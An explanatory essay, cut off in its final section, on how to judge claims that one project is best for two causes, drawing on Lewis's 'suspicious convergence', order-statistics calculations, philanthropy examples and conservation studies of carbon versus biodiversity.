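# Suspicious convergence: judging claims that one intervention helps several causes

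## The claim that one project is best for two causes

A convergence claim says that one project serves two different goals well. Charities, research funders and campaigners often make such claims, usually about something they already support. They might say that a forest programme also lifts farmers out of poverty, or that an arms-control dialogue also helps with artificial intelligence. Some of these claims are true. Gregory Lewis named the more ambitious ones in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), which introduces them with an imaginary conversation. Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she mainly cares about improving human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

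Eleanor has two reasons to doubt Oliver's claim. First, what is best for one thing is usually not best for another, so the claim is improbable whoever makes it. Second, Oliver loves the opera, so he has a motive to find extra reasons to support it. That motive would be a concern even if his claim were modest.

Neither doubt shows that Oliver is wrong. Lewis points out that he could be biased and right, and that it would be a fallacy to call his conclusion false because of where it came from. But the doubts weaken his claim more together than separately. As an invented example, suppose fifty people each champion a different project, and exactly one of the projects is best for welfare. Its champion says so. If attachment leads one in five of the others to believe the same of their own projects, about ten more people make the claim, and a listener who hears it from one of these eleven has roughly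 a one-in-eleven chance of having met the one who is right. If the champions were impartial, still only one project in fifty would be best, but a champion's claim would be good evidence.

### Scoring a project on two goals

Lewis explains the improbability in terms of scores. A project's score on a goal measures how much of that goal it achieves for a given cost, such as lives saved or tons of carbon dioxide kept out of the air per million dollars. With two goals, each project gets two scores. Here are made-up scores for five equally expensive gifts that a town's patron might consider.

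| Gift | Score for the arts | Score for human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 8 | 6 |
| Theatre | 6 | 5 |
| Library | 5 | 8 |
| Sculpture | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 2 | 4 |

Both columns average 5. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, and is the square root of the average squared distance. In each column the distances are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 in some order, so the squares average 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The opera is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above average for the arts and 0.5 above average for welfare. Measuring in standard deviations makes it possible to compare scores in different units, such as lives and tons.

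A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is calculated by expressing each score in standard deviations above or below its average, multiplying each project's two figures, and averaging the products. For the five gifts, the correlation is 0.45. If it were 1, the welfare score could be calculated exactly from the arts score. If it were 0, gifts that did better for the arts would tend to do neither better nor worse for welfare, and if it were below 0, they would tend to do worse. Lewis thinks most pairs of goals have a positive but imperfect correlation, which he calls weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower.

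The opera ranks first in the table for the arts and second for welfare, which is the sort of result weak convergence tends to produce. But the table makes the opera look better for welfare than it is, because it includes only things that a patron of culture would think of. Someone who cares about welfare could also give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and is Lewis's example of a charity that comes top when people search for welfare directly. With the foundation included, the opera may drop to a very distant third for welfare.

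### Four strengths of claim

When people say that a project "also helps" with a second goal, they can mean quite different things:

- The project has some co-benefit. A co-benefit is the good a project does for a goal other than the one it was chosen for. Audiences enjoy the opera, so the opera does something for human welfare.
- It does well on the second goal, meaning that it beats most of the available options per unit of cost.
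- It is near-optimal for the second goal: among the best few per cent of available options, again per unit of cost.
- It is the best available option for the second goal.

A claim that a project merely has a co-benefit is too weak to count as a convergence claim and is rarely worth disputing. Stronger claims deserve more suspicion. If projects' scores on the two goals were uncorrelated, the best of a hundred projects for one goal would have an even chance of landing in the top half for the other, a one-in-twenty chance of landing in the top five per cent, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming first. A positive correlation improves all of these odds, by amounts calculated in the next section, but coming first remains the least likely.

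Advocates also have more motive to claim that a project is best for a second cause than to claim that it has some benefit for it. A donor who prioritizes the second cause has little reason to change plans because of some benefit, but may give the project their whole budget if persuaded that it is best for that cause.

Lewis doesn't object to the weaker claims. He writes that the best project for one cause probably isn't the best for another but is likely to be "pretty good", and he takes this as a reason for people with different causes to approve of one another's work. That seems right where projects' effects on the two causes are positively correlated. But a project can beat most others on the second goal and still achieve a small fraction of what the best available project aimed at that goal alone would.

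In one case from aid policy, the strength of the claim is disputed. In the comments on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, a reader quotes from their own paper on climate policy, which describes a randomised trial in Uganda that paid farmers to conserve forest they owned. The scheme prevented emissions at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide. The paper still advises funders to keep separate budgets for reducing poverty and for the climate, because it would be a suspicious convergence if the best methods for one were also the best for the other. For the climate budget, it recommends paying to protect rainforest, and gives an average cost of $13 per ton in Brazil.

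On those figures, the Ugandan scheme, which also gave farmers cash, looks far cheaper per ton. The figures come from different studies, which may count tons differently, so they don't establish that the scheme is near-optimal for the climate. They do suggest that Lewis's phrase works badly as a refutation. It gives a reason to check the claim, and here checking looks worthwhile.

### The speaker's motive

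Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants rather than the evidence. People can do it without being dishonest. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed that people who want a particular conclusion search their memories, and form and evaluate beliefs, using the strategies most likely to lead to it. *Motivated reasoning in the field*, a 2025 study of judges on the US Circuit Courts, uses a simpler version of the idea, in which people find it easier to gather evidence for what they hope is true than for what they hope is false.

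Kunda also noted that people can reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can build a justification that seems reasonable. Oliver will therefore have a decent argument, but so will the champion of a project that truly serves both goals, so Eleanor can't reliably tell them apart by how reasonable their arguments seem.

An advocate may also sound as if they are rationalising because of their job. The then head of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, made this point in reply to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. She was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but people assumed that she favoured ending extreme poverty and kept asking her to defend it. One conference invited her to defend poverty work on a panel, opposite speakers for animals and for existential risk. So a person who seems to be rationalising may only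 be presenting the best case for a view because someone asked them to. But she added that people who always present the same case can end up believing it more than they should.

### Lewis's examples from effective altruism

Lewis was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good with limited money and time. Few of them would defend the opera. He thought they made Oliver's mistake anyway, and gave examples:

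- People choose a career for ordinary reasons, later adopt the movement's values, and then discover that the career they already have is the best one for them.
- Donors to global poverty charities come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and conclude that poverty charities are still the best place to give.
- Donors to animal welfare charities accept the same thing about the far future and conclude the same thing about animal welfare charities.
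- Enthusiasts for anti-ageing research or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), who would like longer lives themselves, find that these are also among the best buys for everybody else.

In each case someone takes on board a consideration that ought to change a good deal, and the recommendation stays where it was.

Donors tend to reason about charities in two steps. First they name a way present work might help the far future; for example, concern for animals now could make later generations kinder to other species. Then they say that trying to help the far future directly is very speculative. Lewis objects that people stop there. Poverty relief has a solid benefit for the people who receive it, but its benefit to the far future is also speculative, and he had seen no work showing it to be less speculative than the direct approach. Donors also did not seem to change their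 choices within a field. If the far future has become the main reason to fund animal charities, one would expect donors to shift somewhat towards the animal charities that help it most, but Lewis saw people recommending the same ones as before.

He allows for innocent explanations. Someone may keep working on poverty because they reject the case for the far future altogether, or because they give weight to the much wider moral agreement that tropical disease is worth stopping. Another reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* offered a stronger defence of some animal advocates who, influenced by the writer Brian Tomasik, think that a future without widespread concern for animals could contain suffering on an enormous scale. They therefore see spreading that concern now as the most important thing anyone can do for the future, and the match between the two goals follows from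 a short chain of reasoning.

This is a fair reply, and it makes it much more likely that *some* project for spreading concern about animals ranks near the top for the far future. But it doesn't show that this project is the diet campaign the donor was already funding, which the reader's own argument states only as a condition.

Lewis admitted that he had made the same kind of argument for global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine had much to do with its merits. He also said he couldn't think of good examples among causes that aim directly at the far future, and he attributed this either to his own bias or to a selection effect.

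### Nuclear weapons and AI

The missing example may come from work on nuclear weapons, where a funder could say that a nuclear security grant also reduces catastrophic risk from AI. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* of Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, comes close to saying this. It bases its nuclear, AI and biosecurity funding on the single thesis that the world needs great-power cooperation to get through the arrival of transformative technology. The grants in its *2025 Impact Report* include $250,000 for a nuclear dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts and $100,000 to add advanced AI to a curriculum for arms-control negotiators. Founders Pledge does not say that any one grant is best for both causes. Its thesis supports the claim that a grant for one cause has a co-benefit for the other, and perhaps the claim that it does well for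 both.

A grant can mention both nuclear weapons and AI and still serve only one goal. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists $400,000 for a programme to bridge the gap in knowledge between nuclear policy and AI, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* focuses particularly on how new military technologies, including AI, affect escalation and the control of nuclear forces. Such work addresses how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Separate evidence is needed to show that it also reduces the danger from AI itself, such as from a system that its developers can no longer control.

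Credit for reducing AI risk could help a nuclear project win scarce funding. Longview, Founders Pledge and Carnegie belong to a consortium of nuclear funders whose first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Longview reports that the consortium awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in promising proposals. Credit for reducing AI risk could also bring in money from outside the nuclear field. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has already paid for a report and workshop on AI and nuclear weapons by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026).

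*Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls for smaller donors to put $3 million or more a year into nuclear policy, partly to pick up projects that the MacArthur Foundation had abandoned, but expresses uncertainty about whether this is better than funding AI safety or biosecurity. How much an AI co-benefit should sway such a donor depends on the alternatives. Any real co-benefit is enough to decide between two nuclear projects of about equal merit, but moving money from AI safety to a nuclear project requires a much larger one. For a donor who cares only about AI, the nuclear grant would have to reduce AI risk as much as the dedicated alternative does, so it would have to be at least near-optimal for that purpose. A donor who cares about both risks can accept a smaller co-benefit, because the reduction in nuclear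 risk makes up part of the difference.

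## How likely one option is to rank near the top for two goals

The chance that the best project for one goal is also near-optimal for another can be as low as one in twenty or higher than four in five, depending mostly on how closely projects' scores on the two goals are related. Lewis describes three patterns, which are easiest to see on a scatter plot of the projects, with scores on goal A on the horizontal axis and scores on goal B on the vertical axis.

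If the goals are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and how well a project does on A doesn't help predict how well it does on B. Lewis calls this no convergence. In strong convergence, the opposite extreme, the dots lie on a rising straight line, so the best project for A is also the best for B. Weak convergence, the usual case, lies in between, and the dots form a tilted oval. Lewis thinks moral theories also converge weakly, since Kantians and utilitarians start from very different principles but mostly agree that assault, theft and lying are bad.

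### Why the winners differ

Even under weak convergence, the best project for A is usually not the best for B. One reason is that if A and B are only partly related, B must also depend on other factors. Many projects are nearly as good for A as the best one, and at least one of them will probably do better on those other factors by chance. *Why the tails come apart* (2015), an earlier essay by Lewis, makes the same point using the oval of dots. The oval's upper end is rounded rather than pointed, so the dot furthest to the right and the dot furthest up are generally different.

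The other reason is trade-offs. Fast runners tend to throw far, but among elite athletes the relationship may reverse, because training for one event can reduce performance in the other. Similarly, the best charities for one goal could be those that sacrifice the other. Even without trade-offs, chance alone can make the best charity for one goal different from the best for the other, and any trade-offs make it even less likely that one charity is best for both.

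### The odds of a shared winner

Lewis gives no numbers, but a simple case is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n projects, with no ties, and their scores on goals A and B are unrelated. The winner for A is then equally likely to hold any rank on B, so the chance that it also comes first is 1/n, however the scores are distributed. The chance falls quickly as an advocate adds goals. One of Lewis's examples is the claim that veganism is the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. If those four goals were unrelated and there were a hundred diets to choose from, the chance that one diet won on all four would be one in a million.

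Calculating this likelihood for related goals requires more assumptions. Suppose that the projects are independent draws from a large population, that scores on each goal follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), that one correlation, r, describes the relationship between the two goals from the worst projects to the best, and that we know every score exactly.

With two projects, the chance that the same one is better for both goals is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. At r = 0.5 the angle is π/6, so the chance is 1/2 + 1/6, or two in three. If the goals were unrelated, it would be one in two.

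For longer lists, statisticians have a theory of what they call concomitants. A project's concomitant is its score on the second goal, after someone has sorted the projects by the first. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out how likely the concomitant is to hold each rank. Lucas (1979), in *Ordering of Concomitants of Order Statistics, with Applications*, reproduces their formula, which for a shared winner reduces to

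P = n ∫∫ F(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x, y) dx dy.

Here f(x, y) is the probability density of a project scoring x on A and y on B, and F(x, y) is the chance that another project scores lower on both. F is raised to the power n − 1 because all the other projects must score lower on both, and the integral is multiplied by n because any of the n projects could be the winner. At r = 0.5, numerical integration gives the chance that one project ranks first on both as about 29% for ten projects and 11% for a hundred.

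The chance of a shared winner keeps falling as the list of options grows, and it approaches zero if the scores are normally distributed with any correlation below 1. This supports the first of Lewis's three conditions that make a shared winner more likely, which is having few options. In his example, the only choices are giving to the opera and punching people in the face, so it is no surprise that the opera ranks first for many goals.

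The option that ranks first for one goal can still be more likely to rank first for the other than to hold any other rank. Lucas reports this result for nine projects with normally distributed scores, at every positive correlation tried, from 0.1 to 0.95. Lewis makes a similar point about the opera. If Eleanor knew only that the opera was best for the arts, it would also be her best guess for what is best for human welfare, but she should expect that guess to be wrong.

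### The odds of coming close

Donors can often accept the second- or fifth-best option, so they also need to know how high the winner for A is likely to rank on B. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, credits David and Galambos with the result that the winner's expected score on B is r times its expected score on A, with both measured in standard deviations above average. The best of a hundred normal scores averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner for A averages about 2.5r on B. At r = 0.5 that is 1.25, near the 90th percentile, and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If near-optimal means the top 5%, the odds for a hundred projects are roughly as follows.

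| Correlation r | Average score on B of the winner for A | Chance it is in the top half for B | Chance it is in the top 5% for B | Chance it is first for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 74% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 92% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | over 99% | 62% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | over 99% | 86% | 48% |

How plausible the claim is depends heavily on the strength of the correlation, which is Lewis's second condition, and on how strong the claim is. At r = 0.5, Eleanor should readily believe that the best project for the arts does better than most for welfare. Before looking at the details, she should put the chance that it is near-optimal for welfare at about one in three, and the chance that it is the best at about one in nine.

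On a longer list, a project has to be more exceptional to win. With a thousand projects and r = 0.5, the winner for A averages about 1.6 on B, and its chance of being in the top 5% for B rises to about a half. But its chance of being first for B falls, because it has more rivals.

At r = 0.5, only about a quarter of the projects in the top 5% for A are also in the top 5% for B. Even at r = 0.9, the share is a little under two-thirds. The overlap at moderate correlations is therefore too small to support one reader's objection, in the comments on Lewis's essay, that under weak convergence the set of great projects for one goal is almost the same as the set for the other.

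The reader's better point is that vegan diets are a large class, which could include the best diet for animals, the best for the environment and the best for taste, even if these are three different diets. Lewis accepted this but still found it a bit surprising that a minority of diets would keep ranking first on such different measures. By the same reasoning, a whole field of work is much more likely to contain something excellent for each of two goals than one particular grant is to be excellent for both.

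### When the first goal is the better guide

These odds assume that the scores are known, but in practice people estimate them, and for some goals they estimate very badly. A donor to a poverty charity might argue that nobody can tell which projects help the far future, so the best available method is to pick what is best for the poor and rely on the correlation between the two goals.

Lewis allows in a note that it can be right to choose a project for B by its score on A. That is so when the score on A predicts the project's true score on B better than a direct estimate does. If direct estimates of B have a correlation of q with the truth, picking the best-looking of a hundred projects gives an average true score of 2.5q. If people can measure A exactly, picking the project with the highest score on A gives 2.5r, where r is the correlation between true scores on A and B. With q = 0.2 and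 r = 0.5, the indirect method averages 1.25 and the direct one only 0.5.

It is hard to estimate r. A donor who can't tell which projects help the far future has little basis for saying that projects that help the poor also help the far future. Anyone with good grounds for a high r has some knowledge of what makes a project good for B, and could use it to search directly for such projects, or combine the two methods as Lewis suggests. The indirect method should work better mainly when people understand some general link between the goals better than they understand the individual projects.

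### Heavy tails

Lewis's third condition, which comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, is that the scores have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A few projects therefore score far higher than the rest.

Charities do seem to be like this. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of health interventions, in which the best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. The distribution was roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the figures followed a bell curve. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Dickens (2025) fitted a power law, which has an even heavier tail, to estimates for 93 global health interventions. The match was reasonable, though a lognormal might also fit.

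Lucas notes that any transformation that keeps scores in the same order leaves all the rank probabilities unchanged. Heavy tails may stretch the oval until it sharpens to a point, as Lewis thinks, but stretching a scale can't change which project ranks first on it. For the hundred projects with r = 0.5, replacing each score s with e to the power s, where e is about 2.72, makes the scores lognormal, with a few projects far ahead. Every project keeps its place on both lists, so the chance of a shared winner is still 11%.

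(The correlation does change. Calculated from the exponentials it is about 0.38, although the projects are the same. Anyone who wants to use the table above with lognormal data should take logarithms before calculating r.)

Heavy tails do make a shared winner more likely if they come from something the two goals share. Suppose a project's score on each goal is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that goal. If one project in the hundred has an enormous shared part, perhaps because it would end the use of coal and so cut both carbon emissions and deaths from dirty air, it will almost certainly rank first for both goals. If the enormous values are in the specific parts, the winner for A will be a project with a huge advantage that is irrelevant to B, and its chance of also winning on B will be close to 1/n. Ledford and Tawn (1998) draw a similar distinction in *Concomitants of extremes*,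 where they fix how each score is distributed and then examine how the chance of a shared winner in very long lists depends on the way the extremes are linked. The health data cover one goal, so they can't show whether the tail is shared with any other.

Heavy tails certainly increase the loss from choosing a project that is good but not the best. At r = 0.5, the winner for A averages 1.25 on B, while the winner for B averages 2.5. If value is the exponential of the score, that gap of 1.25 means about 3.5 times less value. More generally, if the best project for B is worth K times the median one, the winner for A is typically worth K to the power r times the median. With Ord's figure of 50 and r = 0.5, the winner for A is worth about 7 times the median, but only about a seventh as much as the best. Even at r = 0.9, the donor gives up about a third of the value. These figures may be somewhat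 too pessimistic, since errors in the estimates make projects look more different than they are.

They may also be too optimistic, because an exponential is never negative and some projects do harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* argues that much of the appeal of effective altruism depends on the best projects doing orders of magnitude more good than average ones. The "other heavy tail" refers to efforts that backfire. A project that is superb for A could backfire for B.

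### One all-rounder or two specialists

For a donor who cares about both goals, a project that ranks tenth on each list might do more good in total than the top project on either list. Whether it does depends, again, on how heavy the tails of the distributions are.

niplav (2024), in *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, compares the two cases with simulated projects for helping wild animals, scored on effectiveness and on popularity. When both scores are normal, some projects do well on both, and compromise looks sensible. When both are lognormal, the projects that are outstanding on one measure are so far ahead that the compromises look poor, and niplav suggests maxing out on one measure, or backing several projects that each max out on a different one. With one score of each kind, the answer is unclear.

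Suppose a hundred projects are scored on two unrelated goals, A and B, and one standard deviation on A is worth as much as one on B. The specialist that ranks first on A averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on A and 0 on B. Total scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the project with the highest total averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. If it is an even all-rounder, it scores about 1.77 on each goal.

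| Value of a score s | Even all-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| s | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| e to the power s | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| e to the power 2s | 69 | 152 |

If value is simply the score, the all-rounder wins comfortably. With exponential value it is slightly behind, and when the spread of scores doubles it achieves less than half as much. The break-even point comes when the best project for a goal is worth about 6.6 times the median one. At Ord's ratio of 50 to 1, the all-rounder would be worth about 32 and the specialist 51. (A project with the same total but an uneven split does better than this, since most of its value comes from its stronger goal, but then it is halfway to being a specialist.)

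This argument against projects that try to serve two goals depends on the goals being unrelated. If scores on the two goals correlate at r = 0.5, high scores occur together more often, and the best all-rounder averages about 2.2 on each goal. At the same ratio of 50 to 1, the all-rounder is then worth about 59 and the specialist about 57.

It also depends on being able to tell which projects are best. A reader of niplav's post raised this about pandemic prevention, where one might care about both ordinary outbreaks and the risk of human extinction. In her example, portable air cleaners help mainly with ordinary outbreaks, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in bunkers help mainly with extinction risk, and making such lamps commercially viable looks fairly good for both. She wrote that if she can't distinguish a project at the 70th percentile from one at the 99th, a specialized project may turn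 out to be mediocre for one goal and irrelevant to the other. niplav replied that this probably doesn't change much.

Poor estimates strengthen the case for an all-rounder. A donor with noisy estimates should use shrinkage, pulling each estimate towards what was expected beforehand, and pulling noisier ones further. A project that looks 50 times as good as the median probably isn't, so the adjusted estimates are less spread out than the true values, and a narrower spread favours all-rounders. If the true ratio is 50 to 1 and the goals are unrelated, the even all-rounder becomes the better bet once the correlation between estimated and true scores (on the logarithmic scale) drops below about 0.5. Estimates of how much a project reduces the risk of a rare catastrophe could easily be that poor.

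However, other people may already have taken the projects that do well on both measures, as a commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* noted. Among the projects left for a donor to choose from, the two scores would then be less correlated than on the full list, or even negatively correlated.

A donor who wants progress on both goals can also split the money between two specialists, the top option for each goal. If the goals are unrelated and half a budget buys half the value, whether splitting is better depends on how scores translate into value. If value is the exponential of the score, the split produces about 6.6 for each goal, compared with 5.9 from an all-rounder that scores equally on both. If value equals the score, the split produces 1.25 for each goal, compared with 1.77 from the all-rounder.

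### The Tinbergen rule

Economists have an older argument for using two projects. Under the Tinbergen rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government with several independent policy targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments.

Suppose a government wants to prevent a million tons of carbon emissions and lift 1,000 families out of poverty. Each million dollars it spends on a forest programme prevents 200,000 tons and lifts 100 families out of poverty. Spending $5 million meets the carbon target but lifts only 500 families out of poverty. Spending $10 million meets the poverty target but prevents twice as much carbon as planned. If the government can choose only how much to spend on forests, it can hit both targets exactly only by luck. Suppose it can also fund a cash programme that lifts 400 families out of poverty per million dollars and does nothing for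 the climate. It can then hit both targets for $6.25 million by spending $5 million on forests and $1.25 million on cash.

The forest programme in this example serves both targets and is still worth having. The rule requires a second instrument, but each instrument can serve more than one target. The rule is also about hitting fixed targets exactly, whereas donors usually want as much as possible of two good things. For them, one project can be enough if it is good enough at both.

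Hauke Hillebrandt, whose climate paper compared the forest schemes in Uganda and Brazil, sees similarities between suspicious convergence and the Tinbergen rule. In a comment on Lewis's essay, he says its argument led him to change Let's Fund, which he had been running and which tried both to do research and to move money to effective causes. He put less into the crowdfunding to focus on one thing. His paper applies the same thinking to foreign aid. It argues that rich countries might be right to fund gas power stations in poorer ones, as they sometimes do, even if they also want to cut emissions, because energy is vital for development. In his view, aid should do whatever most reduces poverty, while other money does whatever most reduces emissions.

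Separate projects are better only when the tails are heavy, the correlation between the two goals is low, and estimates are good enough to identify the best projects. For aid and climate, the correlation may well be low. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that poor people aren't major polluters, and that low energy consumption is one of the reasons they are poor. Projects that reach the poorest people will therefore tend to have few emissions to cut. The Center warns that donors who count the same money as both aid and climate spending may end up with bad climate projects, ineffective development projects, or projects that are bad at both.

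Even when the correlation is low, an option can rank near the top for both goals, and the Ugandan scheme could be one that does. If it costs as little per ton as its trial suggests, it should get climate funding even without counting the cash that reaches farmers. Hillebrandt's separate budgets would make that comparison easier, because the managers of the climate budget would have to judge the scheme on its cost per ton alone.

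## How often real interventions serve two goals well

Nobody appears to have measured how often a project that does well against one catastrophic risk also does well against another. Measuring it would require scoring many projects on each risk, and nobody can observe how much a project did to prevent a catastrophe that didn't happen.

A listener needs a base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind turn out to be true. The closest substitutes come from fields where researchers have scored many options on two goals. In conservation, the best land for storing carbon is mostly not the best land for wildlife. In nutrition, healthy foods also tend to do little environmental harm.

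### Land for carbon and land for wildlife

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) studied the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America, using data on about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs. They divided the region into 16,263 squares, each ten kilometres across, and trained a program to pick 4,800 of them, about 30%, for restoration. In their model, trees regrow in the restored squares and spread seed to neighbouring ones. The carbon score depends on how tall each species grows and how dense its wood is. The species score depends on how much of each species' population ends up on restored land, and a critically endangered species counts 64 times as much as one in no danger.

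The team made one plan for carbon, one for threatened species, and one that gave the two goals equal weight. The carbon and species plans shared 34.5% of their squares. Two plans made of randomly chosen squares would share about 29.5%, so the best squares for carbon were only slightly more likely than a random square to be among the best for species. If the scores follow bell curves, this overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the carbon and species scores.

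The true relationship could be a little weaker or stronger. Every plan also gave half its weight to keeping costs down, which should have favoured the same cheap squares and increased the overlap. But the team had to draw some growth rates and extinction risks at random, and when it reran the species plan with different draws, the runs agreed on only 74% of the squares. Better data might therefore bring the two plans somewhat closer.

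Silvestro and colleagues suggest why the two plans differ. The carbon plan favoured long stretches of tropical coast, probably because trees there grow fast and store a lot of carbon. The species plan picked scattered squares, probably because threatened species are scattered. Many of those species also make poor carbon stores because some are small trees and others are giants that take decades to mature.

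Other studies of land have found similarly weak relationships. *Integrating carbon stocks and landscape connectivity for nature‐based climate solutions* compares stored carbon in Ontario with connectivity, a measure of how easily animals can move through a landscape. The rank correlation with connectivity, which uses each place's rank instead of its score, was 0.07 for forest carbon and 0.09 for soil carbon.

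*Multi-objective optimization can balance trade-offs among boreal caribou, biodiversity, and climate change* covers 665 areas across the range of Canada's boreal caribou and finds the best land for each of six objectives, such as caribou habitat, soil carbon and refuges from a warming climate. Only one of the fifteen pairs of objectives overlapped clearly, with 79% of the land chosen for either objective chosen for both. But those two objectives were nearly the same, since one was to cover many species at risk and the other many taxonomic groups of those species.

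It can be hard to predict which goals will go together. *Ecosystem Services in Conservation Planning* found that in British Columbia, the timber in many carbon-rich forests is worth little because uneven slopes make harvesting expensive, though one might expect forests rich in carbon to be rich in timber too. It also found that correlations between biodiversity and the other benefits of land were fairly weak and sometimes negative.

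*Ecosystem Services Modeling as a Tool for Defining Priority Areas for Conservation* found an exception in a landscape with only fragments of forest left. The best areas for carbon and the best areas for habitat overlapped by up to 60%, because both depended on the same surviving blocks of forest.

### The cost of choosing for one goal

In the Atlantic Forest, the species plan stored 30 to 37 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 69 to 70 for the carbon plan. It also cost about 18% more, so it stored roughly two-fifths as much carbon per dollar. The species plan therefore has a substantial climate co-benefit, but a funder who cares only about the climate should still prefer the dedicated alternative, meaning the best available project aimed only at that goal.

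The carbon plan can sound good or bad for species depending on how its results are described. It reached more than 98% of species, but left 42 to 55 with no restored land, roughly ten times as many as the species plan did. Rare species are a better test than the overall percentage, because restoring 30% of a region in almost any pattern would reach most of the widespread species. About 420 species started in the two highest categories of extinction risk. The carbon plan left 15 to 38 of them there, and the species plan left at most one.

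### Joint plans

The plan that gave carbon and species equal weight did well on both. It stored about 18% less carbon than the carbon plan, at almost the same cost, and left only 3 to 16 species without restored land.

Joint planning looks good elsewhere too. *Strengthening synergies*, a report on global conservation targets, finds that a joint plan can store nearly 80% as much carbon as a plan made for carbon alone, and do 95% as much for biodiversity as a plan made only for that. *Global synergies and trade-offs between multiple dimensions of biodiversity and ecosystem services* finds that a biodiversity plan can protect far more ecosystem services, with minimal loss to biodiversity, if planners account for those services from the start. *Strategic land reallocation enhances carbon sequestration and biodiversity protection* reports gains for both goals in Great Britain without a loss of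 agricultural productivity.

A plan contains many sites, so it can do well on two goals by including some sites for each. These results therefore don't show that the same sites are good for both goals.

The overlaps in the Atlantic Forest show that much of the joint plan's success came about this way. The joint plan shared 63% of its squares with the carbon plan and 53.3% with the species plan, which adds up to 116.3%. That sum counts squares in all three plans twice, but they make up at most 34.5% of the joint plan, because the carbon and species plans overlap by no more than that. So at least 82% of the joint plan's squares were also in a single-goal plan, at least 47% were in exactly one, and at most 18% were compromises found in neither.

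A funder with a large budget can copy the joint plan by backing a mixture of projects. The 34.5% overlap is more relevant to someone deciding on a single grant, who can't spread money this way.

Planners can still gain a lot by adjusting a project for the sake of a second goal. Silvestro and colleagues also tested their program on 100 simulated regions with 500 invented species each. When the program aimed only at carbon and low cost, 30% of species moved to a lower category of extinction risk. When species received a quarter as much weight as carbon, more than 70% did, and the carbon gained per dollar fell by only about 10%. The extra benefit came from restoring different land, so the original carbon plan should not get credit for it. Someone who says that a project serves a second goal should be able to point to something they changed for that goal, or explain why nothing needed changing.

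(Four of the eight researchers co-founded a company called Captain Technologies, and their planning software is called CAPTAIN. They may have a commercial interest in showing that planners need help with trade-offs.)

### Competing uses of nature

Restoring almost any part of a forest helps both carbon storage and wildlife at least a little. But when people already use an ecosystem, helping one group can harm another.

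Howe, Suich and colleagues (2014), in *Creating win-wins from trade-offs*, reviewed research on trade-offs and synergies in the use of ecosystems. They found 1,324 potentially relevant papers and kept 92, which gave 231 records of what happened, or might happen, when people used an ecosystem. They counted a trade-off when one group's use reduced what another group could get from the ecosystem or made that group worse off, and a synergy when the opposite happened.

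| Outcome, actual or potential | Records |
|---|---|
| Trade-off | 149 |
| Synergy | 45 |
| Both | 35 |
| Too little evidence | 2 |

About one record in five was a clear synergy. Adding the records that contained both raises the share to about one in three.

Trade-offs occurred in 81% of cases where at least one group had a private interest, such as a logging company's interest in timber, and in about 60% of other cases. Winners were three times as likely to have a private interest as a public one, and losers were seven times as likely to have a public interest as a private one.

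Many of these conflicts seem to have been avoidable. Of the explanations the original papers gave for trade-offs, 22% were failed management and 20% were a failure to consider everyone affected or all the benefits. Howe and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to create a win-win by finding out why trade-offs happen than by planning for a win-win from the start.

The one-in-five figure could be too low because, as Howe and colleagues point out, researchers may find trade-offs more interesting and report them more often. It could also be too high, because people can mistake a trade-off for a win-win. Ecosystem Services for Poverty Alleviation (ESPA) was a research programme that spent nine years on 125 projects in more than 50 countries. Its policy brief *Wellbeing* advises caution about supposed win-wins between ecosystems and human prosperity, because they may hide losses for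 disadvantaged people. For example, a scheme can raise a village's average income and still take grazing land from its poorest families. A study that recorded only the average would count that as a success for both goals.

### Foods, health and the environment

The two goals go together much better for food. In *Multiple health and environmental impacts of foods*, Clark, Springmann and colleagues (2019) looked at how an extra daily serving of each of 15 foods relates to five health outcomes in adults and five kinds of environmental damage.

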